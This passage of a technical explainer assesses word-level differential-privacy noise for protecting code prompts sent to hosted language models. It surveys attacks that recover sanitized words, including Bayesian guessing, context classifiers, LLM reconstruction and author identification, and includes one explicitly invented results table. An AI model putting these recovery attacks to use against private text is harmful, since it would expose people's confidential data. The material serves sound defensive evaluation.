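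The counts also vary between words and depend on the software. In the reproduction by Carpentier and colleagues, at ε = 19, the approximate search returned "spacecraft" unchanged 385 times in 1,000 and "hockey" 593 times. The exact search returned them unchanged 985 and 996 times.

The published averages resemble those of the approximate search. A client that used them to pick ε = 25 would expect one word in nine to stay unchanged, but if it then ran the exact search, it would send almost the whole prompt as written. The counts are only useful if the client makes them with the code it will run.

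### The best possible guess

A changed word isn't necessarily hidden. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best guess a host can make. Both authors also worked on InferDPT. Suppose the host receives the word y and knows the mechanism. By Bayes' rule, its best guess is the word x that maximises

$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\cdot\Pr[x],$$

where Pr[x] is how common x is in this kind of text.

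In the four-token example with SanText at ε = 2, `sorted` stays unchanged 68 percent of the time, and `sort` becomes `sorted` 25 percent of the time. A host that receives `sorted` and knows nothing else should guess `sorted`. But if the host knows that `sort` is five times as common as `sorted` in the company's prompts, `sort` is the better guess, because 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 is more than 1 × 0.68 = 0.68. This doesn't break the guarantee, which doesn't cover what the host already knows.

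The surrounding words add a third factor, the probability of seeing that context if x was the original. Calculating it exactly is impractical, so Tong and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to judge whether a candidate fits the rest of the sanitised sentence. They applied it only to the ten best candidates from the simpler formula.

They attacked CusText+ and SanText+ on film reviews, news, business reviews and a set of question-answer pairs. In one version of the attack, the host knew the exact word frequencies of the private texts, and they treated the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. In the other, more realistic version, the host estimated the frequencies from 1,000 other sentences in the same dataset. On film reviews protected with CusText+ at ε = 4, the first version recovered 52.5 percent of sensitive tokens and the second recovered 50.3 percent.

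The host recovers half of the words, far more than the share that come back unchanged. In a CusText group of 20 at ε = 4, the formula gives the original word a weight of 1 and each of the 19 alternatives a weight of at least e⁻², so a word comes back unchanged at most 28 percent of the time. The host probably does better than this because each group contains one or two common words and many rare ones, and guessing the common one is usually right.

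Older attacks that ignore frequency can make a system look much safer than it is. On news articles at ε = 1, an attack that picked the nearest embedding recovered less than 9 percent of tokens, about a third of what a trained model recovered. The ten-token test used to evaluate RanText and Cape uses the same kind of simple attack, so it may overstate their protection.

The "bound" for the attack that uses context isn't a true limit either, because it depends on how well a small BERT model judges context. An attack with a better language model could beat it. Tong and colleagues say the exact limit is still an open question.

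### Asking a language model to undo the noise

In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied Laplace noise to 284 short Wikipedia passages, using 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings. They then gave the noisy text to chatbots, told each one that it might have seen the original, and asked for the original back. This method did not use the probabilities.

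They counted an attack as successful if it recovered at least one name, date, place or similar item that the noise had removed. By this measure, they reported a 94 percent success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ε = 12. The share of removed items that were recovered is a better measure, and it is much lower.

| ε | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one item | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, share of items | Llama 3 70B, share of items | OPT-6.7B on unseen text, share of items |
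|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 77% | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| 12 | 94% | 56% | 32% | 18% |

The models restore some of the text from memory. In one passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, the noise removed the host city and changed "59th" to "31st". The models restored both, along with the title of the previous year's winning song. Anyone who recognised the contest could look up these facts, but nobody outside the company can look up what `HERON_EXEMPT` refers to.

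The test in the last column is closer to the case of a private codebase, because the model had not seen those passages in training. Pang and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on thousands of pairs of noisy and original texts. It still recovered 8 percent of the removed items at ε = 8 and 18 percent at ε = 12. OPT dates from 2022, so a current model would probably do better. But the passages were about public events, which the model may have known from other sources.

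Meisenbacher and colleagues ran a similar attack in 2025 with stronger models and private-looking text, including customer reviews, emails and forum posts. Their attacker knew the mechanism and ε, sanitised three example texts, and put each original with its sanitised version in the model's instructions. The attacker also told the model to keep the text the same length, since word-by-word noise never changes it.

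After SanText added noise to Yelp reviews, GPT-4o mini brought the text closer in meaning to the original at every setting. The similarity score, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.40 to 0.54 at ε = 1 and from 0.50 to 0.67 at ε = 3.

They also tested whether an attacker could tell which of ten reviewers had written a text, and the results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. A classifier identified the right author for 95 percent of the original reviews. At ε = 1, accuracy was 42 percent for a classifier trained on ordinary reviews and 85 percent for one trained on reviews sanitised in the same way. A client that tested only the first of these would conclude that ε = 1 hides authors fairly well, although a host can easily train the second.

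Rewriting the reviews with GPT-4o mini lowered both figures, to 32 and 74 percent, because the model replaced some of the reviewers' style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that clients run this kind of reconstruction themselves before sending a text. Doing so doesn't reduce privacy if the model sees only the noisy version. The effect isn't reliable, though, and at ε = 2, rewriting with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the first classifier's score from 44 to 59 percent.

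### Predicting whether a noisy prompt is still useful

At any single ε, the noise degrades some prompts much more than others. Carpentier and colleagues used the repaired mechanism to add noise to news articles, had Llama-3-8B summarise them, and scored each summary by its similarity to the original article. At ε = 500, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62. Summaries of the unprotected articles averaged 0.86.

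They therefore proposed deciding for each prompt whether to send anything. The client runs a small language model, with at most a billion parameters, on its own machine to do the task on both the original text and the noisy text. The client then measures how similar the noisy text and the two answers are to the original text, and feeds these three scores and ε into a regression that predicts how well the large model will do. If the predicted performance is poor, the client sends nothing and keeps the small model's answer to the original text.

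The test used 1,500 news articles, which Llama-3-8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised or translated into French. The best result came from translation with Gemini, where a prediction based on ε alone was too optimistic by more than 0.1 for 25 percent of prompts. Adding the small model's scores reduced this share to 5 percent. The average reduction over both tasks was about 10 percentage points.

Carpentier and colleagues overstate the best case when they describe it as saving 20 percent of all paid requests. They counted a request as wasted whenever the prediction was more than 0.1 too high, so a translation predicted to score 0.95 that scored 0.84 counts as a waste, although it is probably usable. They did not set a minimum score and count how many requests scoring below it the client would have avoided.

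The filter also weakens the guarantee, because the decision to send depends on the private prompt. Carpentier and colleagues give the extreme case of a one-token prompt, where the only version good enough to pass may be the original. The leak is smaller for long prompts, but it grows if the client keeps drawing new noise until a version passes, since this selects the versions closest to the original.

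The similarity score is a weak check for code because it would barely change if `first` became `last`. Running the program would be a better check. The small model could write a program from the noisy prompt, and the client could run the developer's tests on it. That program might fail only because the small model isn't good enough, so the client would also need to test one written from the original prompt. If the second program passes, the client has no reason to send the prompt to the host.

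### Removing the noise inside protected hardware

In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) looked for the ε at which a host can begin to read a prompt. The noise hardly affects the answer in their system, so they could choose ε almost entirely by how well it protects the prompt.

SpliTEE runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the host's processor that the host itself cannot look into. These areas are slow, so the protected area hands the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics card. It adds noise η to each input x first, and removes its effect afterwards:

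$$W(x+\eta) - W\eta = Wx.$$

The protected area computes Wη in advance. Only rounding errors damage the answers, and these errors grow with the noise. At ε = 1, 84 of 100 answers were identical to the unprotected model's, and at ε = 10 all 100 were. The system took about half as long as running everything inside the protected area, but was still about eight times slower than using the graphics card alone.

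The ε here is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, not of metric differential privacy. It means that, for the host, telling apart two prompts that differ in one token is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or one centred at ε, both with a standard deviation of 1. At ε = 1, a host that initially considers the two prompts equally likely can guess correctly at most 69 percent of the time.

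For a whole prompt of n tokens, the parameter becomes √n·ε, which is 10 for 100 tokens at ε = 1 and formally guarantees practically no protection. It would be another 13 times larger if it counted all 169 protected operations in one pass through Llama-3.2-3B. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count them, because the noise would be overwhelming, and rely on an attack to assess privacy instead.

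The attack used a copy of the model, trained on 1,800 public prompts to turn the noisy inputs back into text, and was tested on 500 other prompts.

| Noise | Similarity of the reconstruction to the original |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| ε = 1 | 5% |
| ε = 1,000 | 7% |
| ε = 2,500 | 78% |

They conclude that ε = 1 is safe by a wide margin. It is probably safe, but the margin is smaller than it appears from the table, because a simpler attack should work at ε well below 2,500. In the first layer, the host receives a scaled version of each token's embedding plus noise. The host knows the model's weights, so it can compute the noiseless version for all 128,256 tokens and find the one closest to what it received.

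The noise formula gives an estimate of when this search would succeed. If the layer's scaling weights are roughly equal, the noise has a standard deviation of about 825/ε, in units where two unrelated tokens are about 78 apart. The search picks the wrong token when the noise moves a vector more than half that distance, or 39, toward another token. At ε = 1,000, 39 is 47 standard deviations, so the search would almost never fail, and at ε = 200 it is still more than nine. At ε = 1 it is only 0.05, and one noisy vector reveals next to nothing. The trained model found nothing at ε = 1,000 because it was a weak attack. Choosing ε by experiment has this problem in general, because the failure of one attack doesn't show that a better one would fail too.

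### Why no setting gives full privacy and full quality

In *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that the trade-off between privacy and quality is unavoidable when a client randomises its prompt and sends it to an ordinary model. They use ε_p for the privacy leakage, meaning how much more of the prompt an attacker recovers from the protected version than from an unrelated one. It is not a noise parameter. They use ε_u for the loss of quality.

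The proof compares three probability distributions of embeddings: P for the original prompt, P̃ for the protected prompt and P̌ for one that has nothing to do with the original. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Two lemmas give

$$\epsilon_p \ge C_1\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde P, \check P), \qquad \epsilon_u \ge C_2\,\mathrm{TV}(P, \tilde P).$$

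A protected prompt that looks unlike random text leaks something, and one that looks unlike the original loses quality. By the triangle inequality the two distances add up to at least the distance from P to P̌, so

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}\,\epsilon_p + \epsilon_u \;\ge\; C_2\,\mathrm{TV}(P, \check P).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the protection method. If C₁ and C₂ were both 0.2 and the original never resembled the unrelated prompt, leakage and quality loss would add up to at least 0.2 under any method.

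A client can't use the theorem to choose a setting, because nobody has measured its constants for a real model. The theorem also relies on an assumption that is doubtful for code: C₂ is positive only if the protected prompts that work almost as well as the best one are sufficiently rare. Consistently renaming every private identifier can produce a prompt that works about as well as the original almost every time. C₂ would then be close to zero, and so would the bound.

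The theorem also doesn't cover methods that change the model or undo the noise, such as AloePri and SpliTEE. It describes the limits of adding noise to text fairly well, but it doesn't rule out other ways to protect a code prompt with little loss in the quality of the generated code.

### A procedure for code prompts

A team that wants to send code prompts with word-level noise could choose ε as follows.

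1. **Write down the secrets.** In the insurance prompt, these are the codename, the constant `HERON_EXEMPT`, the format of a policy number and the fact that some policies escape the check. Noise on single tokens can't reliably hide the last one, so the team has to remove it from the prompt or accept that the host will learn it.
2. **Calculate the formal target.** For CodeLlama, where tokens are roughly 2 units apart, limiting the odds between neighbours to a factor of e² requires ε = 1. The average noise is then 4,096 units long and the output is random. Tokens start to survive at around ε = 300, where the limit is e⁶⁰⁰. The team will have to rely on measurements instead, and should say so when it reports the setting.
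3. **Find the range that matters.** Run the exact code that will go into use on the company's own identifiers, at many values of ε, and record how often each comes back unchanged. With Llama-3's embeddings, Carpentier and colleagues saw nearly all the change between ε = 300 and 1,250. Look at the identifiers that survive most often, not the average.
4. **Attack the output.** Give the attacker the mechanism, ε, word frequencies from similar code, and pairs of noisy and original prompts. Use a current language model as well as the Bayes formula. Include a full day of one developer's prompts, because repeated names help the host. As a baseline, blank out the secrets completely and see what the attacker can guess from the rest.
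5. **Run the programs.** Measure Pass@1 on the team's own tasks, with tests that the prompt doesn't contain. Compare it with a local model that sees the original prompt, and with simple renaming.
6. **Fix ε for all prompts.** Choosing it separately for each prompt, or retrying when the answer is bad, releases more information about the private text.

The table shows invented results that follow the pattern of the earlier experiments. In this example, the local model alone scores 35, and the team will tolerate an attacker recovering at most 5 percent of the secrets.

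| ε | Tokens unchanged | Secrets recovered | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1% | 1% | 0 |
| 500 | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| 750 | 80% | 77% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 96% | 52 |

Only ε = 250 meets the privacy limit, and there the host's model solves no problems. At the lowest ε where the host's model beats the local model, nearly every secret leaks. The right decision for this team is therefore not to use the method at any ε, and a fair procedure for choosing ε must allow that outcome.

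The samples also have to be large enough. If an attack recovers none of 60 secrets, its true success rate could still be about 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 secrets, again with none recovered. On 164 programming problems, a Pass@1 of 50 has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between settings are weak evidence that one is better.

Published results can't replace these measurements. The attacks by Tong, Pang, Meisenbacher and their colleagues were all tested on prose, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often a host recovers private identifiers from noisy code. There is also no published setting at which word-level noise produced a working program. NOIR produces working programs, but its main results come from settings where its privacy bound is weak.
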